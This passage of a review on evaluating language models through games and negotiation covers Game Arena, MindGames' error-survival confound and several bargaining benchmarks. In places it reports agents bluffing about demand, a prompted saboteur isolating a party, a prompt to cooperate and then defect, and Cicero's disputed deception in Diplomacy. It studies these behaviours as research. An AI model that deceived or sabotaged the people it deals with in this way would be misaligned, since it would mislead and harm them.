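The suite has five board games with no hidden information and three games in which each player lacks some information. Poker players hold private cards, and in Dark Hex each player tries to connect two sides of a board without seeing the other's stones. In bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing how much the other values each item, and both get nothing if they run out of turns. The last two games are for teams of two. Word Association is a version of Codenames, and in the Coin Game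 teammates collect coins on a grid without talking, so they can coordinate only by watching each other's moves.

Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 research scientists, none of them an author of the paper, to rate how much each game requires each of six abilities, from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining). The raters skipped games they did not know. The table shows two of the six ratings and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

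| Game | Highest-rated model | Planning | Social reasoning | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.93 | 0.67 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.40 | 0.47 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.50 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Lines of Action | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.67 | 0.00 | 3 | 0.82 |
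| Dark Hex | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.25 | 1.75 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Poker | GPT-6 Astra | 2.93 | 4.07 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Bargaining | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.14 | 4.14 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Coin Game | GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Word Association | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.22 | 3.89 | 9 | 0.67 |

Overall agreement between the raters was 0.745, an improvement on tags that nobody had checked. But they agreed most about the five open board games (0.77 to 0.82) and less about all the others (0.34 to 0.70), including the four games with a high social rating. The three people who rated the Coin Game disagreed a good deal.

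Gemini 4 Carbon led in six of the nine games it played and came second in two more. In Dots and Boxes it came last of 39 models, although it wrote more than twice as much per turn as any other. Plomecka and colleagues don't discuss this result or report how often each model lost through an illegal move, so Carbon may have played badly or failed to produce legal moves. The top three models on the combined leaderboard have no poker results, because the poker data stop in early October, before those models had played any.

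Models differ less in bargaining than in any other game. By their ratings, the first-placed model has a 64% chance of beating the tenth, compared with 92% in chess. Such small differences have little effect on the models' order in the combined rating, so bargaining, which has the highest social rating of the ten games, probably affects that order less than its one-tenth weight suggests.

Models with similar ratings could differ widely in cost per turn. To compare models, Plomecka and colleagues divide each model's cost per turn in a game by the average for that game, then combine the ratios so that one expensive game cannot dominate. On this scale, Carbon cost 27.7 cents a turn, while Gemini 4 Argon, rated 63 points lower, cost 7.2 cents. GPT-6.1 Sol came within about five points of GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the price (2.4 cents against 24.8). The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna at 0.13 cents, was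 also the weakest. Poker took 72.5% of the budget because a 100-hand match needed about 258 model calls per side.

Plomecka and colleagues then combine the games' ratings with the models' results. A model's score for social reasoning, for example, is its average margin over the other models, with each game weighted by its social rating. They then rescale the scores for each ability so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Carbon ranks first in all six abilities, including planning, even though it came last in a game rated 4 for planning, and social reasoning, even though it had never played poker.

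A numerical fault makes the social scores even less reliable. The routine that calculates ratings for these profiles stopped after one step for bargaining, the game that the experts considered most social. This left the bargaining ratings at 43% of their proper size, so the game counted for too little in the social scores. Even with the fault corrected, the profiles would share TextArena's main weakness, because they count success in a game as evidence of every ability the game is supposed to require.

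### The MindGames competition

MindGames offered fewer games than the other two arenas but drew many more outside entrants. It ran in two stages. In the first, 76 teams competed on an open online ladder, where they could revise and resubmit their agents, and they submitted 944 in total. Teams then froze their best agents for the final stage, and the organisers reset all the ratings. The organisers published all 29,571 recorded games, 25,307 from the ladder and 4,264 from the final stage, including what each player saw and wrote on each turn.

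The Generalization track combined Colonel Blotto, the three-player prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, while the Social Deduction track consisted of Secret Mafia alone. Each of the two tracks had an Efficient division for open models below about 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for any model, including commercial ones accessed through an API. The table shows the final scores in *MINDGAMES*.

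| Track and division | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, Efficient | In2AI, 34.2 | STARS, 26.8 | RLGaming, 25.8 |
| Generalization, Unlimited | In2AI, 38.0 | RLGaming, 37.1 | Odyssean, 34.2 |
| Social Deduction, Efficient | RLGaming, 27.2 | Tungsten, 23.8 | Odyssean, 18.4 |
| Social Deduction, Unlimited | Phoebus, 13.9 | CerebrAI, 7.8 | RLGaming, 3.2 |

In the best-known result, In2AI won both divisions with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that the team had trained on games of this kind. In the Unlimited division it finished ahead of RLGaming and Odyssean, which both used OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 without training it for the games. *MINDGAMES* takes this as a sign that good system design can matter more than model size in structured games.

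The margin was thin, however. Each overall score matches the average of the agent's TrueSkill ratings in the three games. RLGaming's GPT-5 agent was ahead in Blotto (46.0 to 44.5) and Codenames (30.4 to 29.9), but In2AI won overall because of its lead in the prisoner's dilemma (39.5 to 34.9). If the published error margins are standard deviations, the uncertainty in the overall difference is about 1.2 points, which is more than the difference itself. In2AI also had more chances, since seven of the ten highest-rated Unlimited agents in Blotto were versions of its model, and the best of several similar entries tends to owe some of its rating to luck. A safer conclusion is that the small trained model was about level with prompted GPT-5, which is still remarkable.

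Scores from the Unlimited and Efficient divisions can't be compared, because TrueSkill allows for differences between opponents only if enough matches connect the two groups. In Secret Mafia, Phoebus's Unlimited agent won 82.7% of its 52 games and finished with a rating of 13.9, while RLGaming's Efficient agent won 73.1% of its 130 games and finished with 27.2.

### The organisers' audit of their rankings

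The four harnesses treated illegal moves very differently, and so the share of games with an error varied widely.

| Game | What happens after an illegal move | Games with an error, ladder | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | It becomes "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | A second in a row loses the match | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 85.4% | 38.6% |
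| Secret Mafia | Two bad votes in a row remove the player; the harness corrects a bad doctor or detective action | 77.9% | 50.3% |

Letting teams watch their agents fail helped the agents improve a great deal between the stages. In the final stage, 114 of the errors in Blotto were replies that the harness could not parse, and only 11 were replies that used more units than the player had. All 339 errors in Codenames were illegal clues. In Secret Mafia, 399 were invalid moves and 45 were attempts by the doctor to protect a player already out of the game, which usually means the agent had lost track of events.

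RLGaming's winning Mafia agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, another player's error ended the game. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, meaning that agents can rank higher by outlasting others who make illegal moves as well as by playing well. Games that failed lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game, so most ended before anyone had much chance to deceive or detect deception.

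Two unreadable votes can decide a six-player game. Suppose the two mafia players kill one of their four opponents on the first night. If one of the remaining three then casts two unreadable votes in a row, the harness removes that player. That leaves two players on each side, so the mafia win on the first day without having to tell a convincing lie.

The organisers' figure of 50.3% covers both divisions. Among the leading Efficient agents, almost every game had an error, and many of the errors involved the entry from the team Order of the Phoenix, which erred in 111 of its 132 games. The seven agents in the Efficient ranking filled 798 places, enough for 133 six-player games. If no other agents took part, the Phoenix agent played in nearly every game and affected everyone's rating.

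These numbers don't prove that the winner, RLGaming's agent, played badly. The count of opponents' errors appears to include teammates' errors, which would have hurt the agent. Avoiding errors also wasn't enough to win, since Odyssean's agent made none in 106 games and finished third. But the published totals barely measure the winner's skill. RLGaming's agent won 95 games. If those include all 61 games that ended because of others' errors, it won 34 of the 65 games that nobody forfeited, or 52%. If it won only 30 of the 61, it won all 65.

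In Codenames the confound is weaker but still visible. The five ranked Efficient agents won 41% to 58% of their games. The bottom two, STARS and Odyssean, gave illegal clues in about a quarter of their games, while the others did so in fewer than a tenth. Excluding the games each agent lost through its own illegal clue raises the range to 54–63%. Rule-breaking therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap between the best and worst agents. The rest could reflect skill at giving and interpreting clues, other players' errors or luck.

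### Two warning signs, and a case they miss

*MINDGAMES* proposes two warning signs that other arenas could use: errors in more than about 30% of games, and failed games that typically end before half their expected length. When both are present, the organisers advise treating the ranking as a measure of surviving other agents' failures. Secret Mafia clearly meets both conditions. Codenames exceeds the 30% threshold, but its failed games last three to four turns, a larger share of a normal game, so the organisers consider its ranking a mixture of skill and rule-following. They regard the rankings in Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma as the easiest to interpret.

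The organisers chose the thresholds to fit their own judgement of these four games, so the thresholds still need to be tested on another arena. The thresholds also describe a whole game, and forfeits can still distort a single agent's record. In Blotto, for example, the error rate of 8.5% is far below the limit, and the top three Efficient agents caused no forfeits in 446 games. But the fourth-placed agent, from a team called Corleone, won 73 of its 183 matches, 71 of them because the opponent forfeited. It won only two of the 112 matches that both sides completed.

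Nearly all of those free wins probably came from one opponent. Odyssean's Efficient agent forfeited 77 of its 79 Blotto matches, and the other four agents in the ranking won 1, 2, 3 and 71 matches by forfeit, which also totals 77. The system for matching similarly rated agents seems to have kept pairing the two weakest. Corleone's rating of 17.4, compared with Odyssean's 5.5, therefore mainly reflects that Corleone made legal moves.

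Listing each agent's results in a table, with forfeited games shown separately, would make cases like this visible. The organisers recommend doing this and also reporting each agent's win rate in every role. Role matters in Secret Mafia because agents had a consistent advantage when playing as mafia.

### Why TrueSkill and total reward disagree

The organisers also compared TrueSkill with each agent's total reward, which does not account for the strength of the opponents and accumulates with each game. An agent that wins 60% of its games, at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has a total of +6 after 30 games and +40 after 200. Its TrueSkill rating will be much the same at both points if the opponents are equally strong. On the Generalization track, total rewards ranged from about −120 to +170, while the ratings were all between roughly 0 and 50.

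In Secret Mafia, agents in the Efficient division tended to have higher ratings than those in the Unlimited division but lower total rewards, close to zero. Part of this mismatch is not a problem, because an agent that plays only equally strong opponents will win about half of its games and end with a total reward near zero, however strong they all are. *MINDGAMES* suggests that the error-survival confound may explain another part, because beating an opponent that fails still raises an agent's rating.

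Switching to total reward would not solve that problem, because a forfeit earns the same +1 as a win on merit. A large disagreement between the two measures is mainly a reason to check who played whom and how the games ended.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest way to prevent forfeits is to replace illegal moves automatically. In the prisoner's dilemma, this let every game reach its final round. But the substitute move, cooperation, is also a strategic choice. An agent whose replies are always unreadable appears to cooperate unconditionally, and two competent opponents can cooperate with each other while defecting against it. Each then earns 8 points a round, or 40 over the match, compared with 30 if all three cooperate. The faulty agent gets nothing, and its opponents' ratings rise because they exploited a formatting fault.

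The 0% in the organisers' table therefore doesn't mean every reply was legal. The public logs preserve the original text, so someone could count the replacements. Other games would have the same problem. For instance, a default of 7-7-6 in Blotto would give a broken agent a decent strategy, while a skipped turn in Codenames would slow its team down. Allowing several retries, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and then counting the remaining errors would interfere less with play.

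A second remedy is to standardise the opponents. The organisers released the MindGames Reference Set, or MG-Ref, a fixed group of agents from the Efficient finals that had good ratings and made few errors. It has three agents for the Generalization games and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them: 30 of Blotto, 36 each of the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Secret Mafia, in which it plays each role in the game's normal proportions. Only the new agent's rating changes. Teams that use MG-Ref years apart will face the same opponents, and nobody can raise a rating by picking weak ones.

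MG-Ref should greatly reduce the error-survival confound in Secret Mafia. The four reference agents forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games in the final stage. If those rates hold and all four play in the same game, one of them will make a fatal error in 15% to 23% of games, depending on which agent fills the sixth place. The figure for RLGaming's winning agent was 47%. The improvement will be smaller in Codenames because one of the three reference agents, STARS, gave illegal clues in a quarter of its games.

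The set also has weaknesses. The organisers chose the Mafia agents partly from a ranking that they themselves say was dominated by errors, so nobody knows how well these agents deceive or detect deception. Fixed opponents also bring back some of the problems of fixed questions, which arenas were supposed to avoid. The agents are all small models from 2025, so a much stronger newcomer may beat them nearly every time, and its rating would then show little except that it's better than they are. And since the opponents never change and anyone can download them, a team could train an agent to exploit their habits.

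The third remedy controls for luck. Game Arena plays matches in pairs, with the same random start and the seats swapped. Swapping seats matters most where moving first is a large advantage. In Dark Hex, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games, so an agent that often moved first would look stronger than it was. In poker, each model plays the hands its opponent held in the other match, so good cards help both equally.

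Plomecka and colleagues measured how much the pairing helps by calculating the uncertainty in the ratings twice, once treating all matches as separate and once keeping mirrored matches together. The second method gave margins of error 12% narrower in bargaining and 10% narrower in poker, which suggests that some of the luck cancels out. Averaged over all ten games, however, the margins hardly changed. Mirroring also doesn't correct for illegal moves, because a model that can't follow the format will lose from both seats.

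### Separating the model from its prompt and scaffolding

Even a flawless open arena would rate a model together with its prompt and scaffolding, the memory, code or extra model calls a team adds to help it play. These additions can greatly affect results. *MINDGAMES* describes an entry for Secret Mafia built on GPT-5-mini. In the team's own tests, the model won 15.0% of games with a minimal prompt, 31.6% with written advice on strategy, and 70.0% when one copy of the model assessed the situation and another chose the action. RLGaming's Unlimited entry used the smaller GPT-5-nano and rose from 52% to 78% as the team added a structured summary of the game, explicit beliefs about the other players and lessons from past games. The model stayed the same within each test, but the teams chose their own opponents, so the exact figures may not carry over.

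Adding scaffolding can make an agent weaker. Tungsten's 8-billion-parameter model played worse with a notebook for remembering facts between turns. An agent may therefore have a low rating because of an unhelpful addition, even if its underlying model is capable.

The prompt can also supply the behaviour the arena is meant to measure. RLGaming's instructions to GPT-5 for the prisoner's dilemma included cooperating early to build trust and defecting later. If that agent betrays its partners, the rating reflects how well the model carries out a deceptive plan, not whether it would have devised one itself. But in Secret Mafia, several teams reported that their models were reluctant to tell outright lies as mafia, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to training that rewards truthfulness. A model that could lie well but prefers not to may then get the same low rating as one that lies badly.

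Separating these influences requires changing only one at a time. Game Arena comes closer to this because its organisers supply the harness, so differences between models are less likely to come from the entrants' engineering. But the revised harness that raised eight models' ratings also changed their order. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had been behind Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 but moved ahead of Opus 4.7. Even with a common harness, a rating applies only to the model in that setup. A fairer comparison would run each model in several setups and report the spread of its results.

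Open entry is better suited to finding out what some combination of model and engineering can do. Organisers working alone with one standard prompt would have had no reason to expect an 8-billion-parameter model to keep pace with GPT-5, and they would not have seen the many ways in which 76 teams' agents failed. A win is good evidence that a system can beat the others under those rules, but a loss is much weaker evidence about the underlying model, because another team might have won with the same model.

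## Negotiation experiments scored against a known best outcome

In a bargaining experiment, researchers set the seller's cost and the buyer's value and tell each side its own figure. They therefore know the largest possible gain before anyone speaks, and can score a result against it without ranking the agents against each other. A bluff has no such fixed value, because its payoff depends on whether the opponent believes it and how the opponent then acts.

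### Scoring a single deal

Suppose an item costs the seller 80 and is worth 120 to the buyer. A deal at any price creates a surplus of 40. If they agree on 110 in the third round, the seller gains 30, or 75% of the surplus, and the buyer gains 10. If the deal loses a tenth of its value with each round after the first, the two rounds of delay leave $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the surplus. The deal rate is 100%, because it measures only whether the parties agreed.

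In general, let $\pi_B$ and $\pi_S$ be the two sides' profits, $S^*$ the largest possible surplus and $\tau$ the round in which they agree. Each side has a discount factor, $\delta_B$ or $\delta_S$, which is the fraction of its profit that survives one round of delay. Then

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\pi_B + \pi_S}{S^*}, \qquad \text{discounted efficiency} = \frac{\delta_B^{\tau-1}\pi_B + \delta_S^{\tau-1}\pi_S}{S^*}$$

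| Outcome | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 110, third round | 30 | 10 | 100% | 81% |
| Price 100, first round | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Price 125, first round | 45 | −5 | 100% | 100% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The third outcome is an irrational deal, in which one party would have been better off walking away. Researchers have to count these deals separately because the price only moves money from one party to the other and so doesn't affect efficiency.

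Although the largest total gain is known, there is no correct way to divide it without some theory of how the other side will behave. The usual reference is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the two sides take turns proposing a split. Let $b$ be the share that the buyer can secure when it proposes, and $s$ the share that the seller can secure when it proposes. The proposer needs to offer only as much as the other side would get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later:

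$$1 - b = \delta_S\, s, \qquad 1 - s = \delta_B\, b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{1-\delta_S}{1-\delta_B\delta_S}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, a buyer who proposes first gets 53% of the surplus. The buyer's share drops to 16% if its own factor falls to 0.4, and rises to 94% if the seller's falls to 0.4 instead. The more patient side gets most of the surplus because it loses less by refusing an offer and waiting. The formula assumes that rounds are unlimited and that both sides know everything about each other.

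### Nine models in a supply chain

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer, who had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether to expect customers for about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. A buyer with high demand therefore had a reason to pretend its demand was low.

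The quantity matters as well as the payment. When demand is high and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a contract for 80 units creates an expected surplus of about 2,160. A contract for 60 units creates about 1,795, or 83% of that, however the two sides split the surplus.

In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played 240 negotiations against copies of themselves, with four combinations of discount factors. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, given what each can infer from the other's offers.

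| | Rounds | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency | Irrational deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured nearly all the available surplus, but they took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium. The flagship models lose their advantage when efficiency is discounted for delay. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the slowest of the nine models, had an efficiency of 98.7% before discounting and 50.8% after, the lowest discounted efficiency. The older and smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest discounted efficiency, at 79.3%.

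The size of the loss depends heavily on the discount factors, which are only numbers in the prompt. With a factor of 0.4, a buyer loses 60% of its profit for each extra round, though a round between two models takes seconds. When both sides had a factor of 0.9, discounted efficiency was 74.7%, compared with 97.5% for the equilibrium. Liang and Xu describe the measure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay would cost a company. The finding that models bargain longer than they need to is more reliable than the 66.2% figure.

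Sellers' opening offers help explain the extra rounds. In the equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the buyer's answer reveals its demand. The models playing sellers instead opened at 60.5 units on average, halfway between the two likely levels of demand and a poor quantity for either type of buyer. The buyers behaved more strategically. On average, Liang and Xu classified 13.8% of a high-demand buyer's turns as attempts to pass for a low-demand buyer. But the buyers did this least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts it most.

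The irrational deals came mainly from two older models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, even though both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. The losing side was usually the buyer, whose profit is harder to calculate because it depends on uncertain demand. Across all nine models, irrational deals account for 0.56 of the 4.6 percentage points of missing efficiency, so a company looking only at average efficiency could easily overlook them.

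The factors varied in Liang and Xu's experiments together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency between negotiations, and a model's capability accounts for 66% of that 7%. The other 93% comes from something else, such as randomness in the models' replies. Liang and Xu nevertheless conclude that capability determines how much value a model creates.

### A share depends on the other side

When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. A further 1,440 negotiations, in which the three flagship models played each other, suggest that this was mostly because Qwen3-Max is a very weak seller, rather than a very tough buyer. Against the other two models, it took about 60% of the surplus as a buyer but kept only 27.3% as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro, which split the surplus almost evenly with itself, took 66.7% as a buyer and kept 47.9% as a seller, the best result in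 both roles.

Self-play is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform against a different one. Game Arena's team games have the same limitation, because copies of one model fill both places on a team.

The split also depends on the prompt. The buyer's share rose with its patience, as the theory predicts, but much less steeply. With a patient seller and an impatient buyer, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13%, but models playing the buyer got 40.2%. With the patience reversed, they got 70.9% instead of about 91%. Five of the nine models earned more as buyers, on average, when the prompt made them less patient than the company they represented. A company could therefore affect its agent's results considerably through the prompt alone.

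These experiments mostly measure skill with offers rather than persuasion. When Liang and Xu limited the agents to numerical offers, agreement fell only to 96.4% and efficiency to 92.8%. Removing the conversation did change how some models split the surplus, shifting it towards buyers for two OpenAI models and towards sellers for two Google models.

### A counterpart with known rules

When both negotiators are language models, it is hard to tell whose skill or weakness produced the result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which replaces one of the models with a program. The program has a hidden reservation price (the worst price it will accept), a hidden level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but does not influence them.

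When the program makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price $p_{k-1}$ towards its reservation price $r$:

$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r) + \text{noise}$$

If a seller program with a reservation price of 80 last asked for 120 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, it will next ask for about 110, and then about 102.5. Urgency increases $\lambda$ and an aggressive stance reduces it. The program never accepts a loss, and it becomes more likely to accept an offer as the price improves and the deadline approaches. Since the researchers know all these rules, they can calculate a near-optimal strategy against the program and compare each agent with it.

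Thirteen models and three simple programs each played the same 1,800 negotiations. With every offer, the programs concede a fixed fraction of the distance to their own limit. A third of the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept, to test whether agents would walk away. Almost all did, so the differences between agents come from the negotiations where a deal was possible. The table shows seven of the models and the best simple program. The overall share counts a failed negotiation as zero, so it equals the deal rate multiplied by the share won in completed deals.

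| Agent | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Overall share | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
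| Program conceding 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – |

The deal rate hardly separates the newer models. Doubao closed more deals than any other model but won much less from them than Claude Opus 4.6. The simple program also closed 99.9% of its deals, so a high deal rate requires no understanding of the other side. The best models won only about 77% of what the reference strategy would have.

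In every round, the agents also reported their beliefs about the program's reservation price, urgency and stance. The last column shows the average error in these beliefs. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but won a middling share, smaller than that of Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose beliefs were the least accurate. None of the frontier models' beliefs became more accurate over ten rounds, and for some the error grew.

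The models differ little in accuracy, so this comparison alone can't show whether better beliefs would help. Zhang and colleagues tested that directly by giving agents the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, worked out from its offers so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the reference strategy, and 18% for Grok 4.20. Telling the agents the actual traits helped much more, and Opus 4.7 then beat the reference, which is only approximate. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even when it knew the traits, so its problem was using information, whereas the stronger models had trouble bargaining under uncertainty.

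The program's messages gave honest hints about its stance in some versions and almost none in others. All 13 models won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less with the hints. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

The ranking of the 11 models stayed fairly similar when the researchers used price histories of real Amazon products (rank correlation 0.90). But the agents still bargained against the same program. A human buyer might notice that an agent always concedes near the deadline and wait for the concession, whereas the program follows its formula. A high score therefore shows only that an agent bargains well against this type of opponent.

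In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it, whatever its opponents do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials of an auction based on this principle with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, so both models achieved 100% efficiency.

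### Language models against other negotiating programs

Researchers wrote negotiating programs long before language models existed, and some are hard to beat. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with three such programs in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers had six turns each to negotiate prices with everyone on the other side at once. A matching procedure then paired them, with shippers preferring their lowest agreed price and carriers their highest. A carrier's score was its price minus the average price for the route, and an unmatched carrier scored 0.

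The weakest of the three programs lowers or raises its price by a fixed rule. The second estimates how likely the other side is to accept each possible price and picks the offer with the best expected result. The third learned to imitate the second. Each language model played 40 rounds of the market as a carrier and 40 as a shipper. Against the two stronger programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Against the fixed-rule program, they did worse in ten comparisons and better in four, and another four were inconclusive.

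Two of the four wins were due to how the rounds were scored. The fixed-rule carrier averaged −$60.90 because it often agreed to prices below the route's average. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a match in only 3% of its rounds, mostly because its replies took longer than the 90-second limit, but it still won because its average was close to zero. An agent could therefore beat a poor negotiator by forfeiting nearly every negotiation, whereas in Secret Mafia agents gained when their opponents forfeited.

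The result is weak evidence about the best language models. All nine models tested were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, run on a single workstation with one fixed prompt each. The strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, earned more as a shipper than any of the three programs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also disclose that they work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation. Still, the study shows that a language model should have to beat a good conventional program before anyone calls it a strong negotiator, and most experiments in this field don't include such a program.

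The tournament among the programs showed a weakness of one-on-one tests. A program trained by bargaining with one opponent at a time was among the best carriers in a balanced market, where it found a match in 62% of rounds. With nine carriers and seven shippers, it found a match in only 16%. It had learned to get a good price, but it had not learned that a shipper could agree to its price and then choose a cheaper rival. Neither the supply-chain experiment nor TERMS-Bench would detect this problem, because their agents have no rivals.

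De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also cite an older warning about interpreting high scores. MiCRO, a very simple strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four years of an annual contest for negotiating programs by exploiting regularities in the contest's scenarios.

### Six parties and five issues

With more than two parties, an agent has to find a deal that enough of the others will support. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation courses in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, including the project's size and location, which can be combined into 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including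 the company proposing the project and the party funding it. About 55 of the 720 deals pass.

After 24 turns of discussion, the proposing company makes a final offer. With the best prompt, GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81% of games. The proposer had suggested a passing deal at some point in every game, but in about a fifth of them its final offer did not pass. The success rate fell to 60% when the prompt did not instruct agents to infer the other parties' preferences. GPT-3.5 agents succeeded in 20% of games at best, and roughly a fifth or more of the deals they proposed fell below their own minimum.

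Abdelnabi and colleagues then changed the instructions of individual agents without telling the others. A greedy agent had to get as much as possible for itself while still aiming for an agreement. The other agents, instructed to compromise, sometimes adapted to its demands and left it better off. A saboteur received a higher payoff if the talks failed than under any deal. Its prompt suggested isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose but others might support. In some games the saboteur formed a coalition against its target.

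The researchers wrote these goals and the main tactic into the prompt, so the results show that models from 2023 could carry out a plan to sabotage a negotiation, but not whether a model would choose to. The ranking of models is also uncertain, since De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a 2026 reproduction which found that comparing models on these games is less objective than it first appears.

### Interests, reputation and law

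In all these experiments, the prompt gives the agent its costs or scores as exact numbers. A real client may also care about something it hasn't told its agent, such as keeping a small supplier in business. An agent that won 75% of the surplus would score very well even if the deal bankrupted that supplier. In the supply-chain experiment, each agent also knew how patient the other was, and neither had another offer to fall back on.

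Most of the experiments also leave out reputation. A buyer that lies about its demand never meets the same seller again, so a successful lie doesn't affect its later deals. One exception is the persuasion game in *GLEE* (2024), a collection of language-based economic games that also includes games of dividing a sum and agreeing on a price. In the persuasion game, a seller meets a buyer over many rounds, and the product's quality varies each time. The seller can profit from overpraising a bad product, but this may make later sales harder.

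The experiments also leave out the law. The software carries out every accepted deal and never punishes a false statement, whereas outside the laboratory a seller that lies about its goods may have to pay damages, and a company may be able to challenge a contract. Liang and Xu left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies place around such agents, because they wanted to measure the model itself. The irrational deals they report therefore show how often a model makes a mistake, not how often a company would lose money.

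### Diplomacy, where promises do not bind

Unlike these experiments, the board game Diplomacy doesn't guarantee that both sides will carry out a deal. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Before each move they negotiate privately, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A player usually needs another's support to take a defended territory, but promises of support aren't binding. The game has no calculable surplus, so researchers have to score agents by results, as in an arena.

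Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning system. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to fit that plan. In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

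Cicero's developers said they had built it to be largely honest, because its messages reflected the moves it intended at the time, although its plans could change later. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in their survey *AI Deception* (2023). In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there. This was deception as defined earlier if Cicero planned the attack when it made the promise, but if it planned to keep the promise and later found a better move, it broke the promise without having lied. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether individual messages were deceptive and partly about whether a system is honest if it drops its promises whenever its plan changes.

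Cicero's results are also poor evidence of persuasive skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied two dozen games between Cicero and people, assessing its moves separately from its messages. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but mainly through strategy. It was weak at both deceiving and persuading them.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) presents a harness that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without the special training on records of human games that Cicero needed. Duffy and colleagues revised the written description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game. Larger models generally played better. Researchers can also use the harness to replay a critical moment many times, changing one message to see whether the other players act differently.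 This tests persuasion more directly than counting supply centres at the end of the game.

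## Hidden-role games scored by who wins

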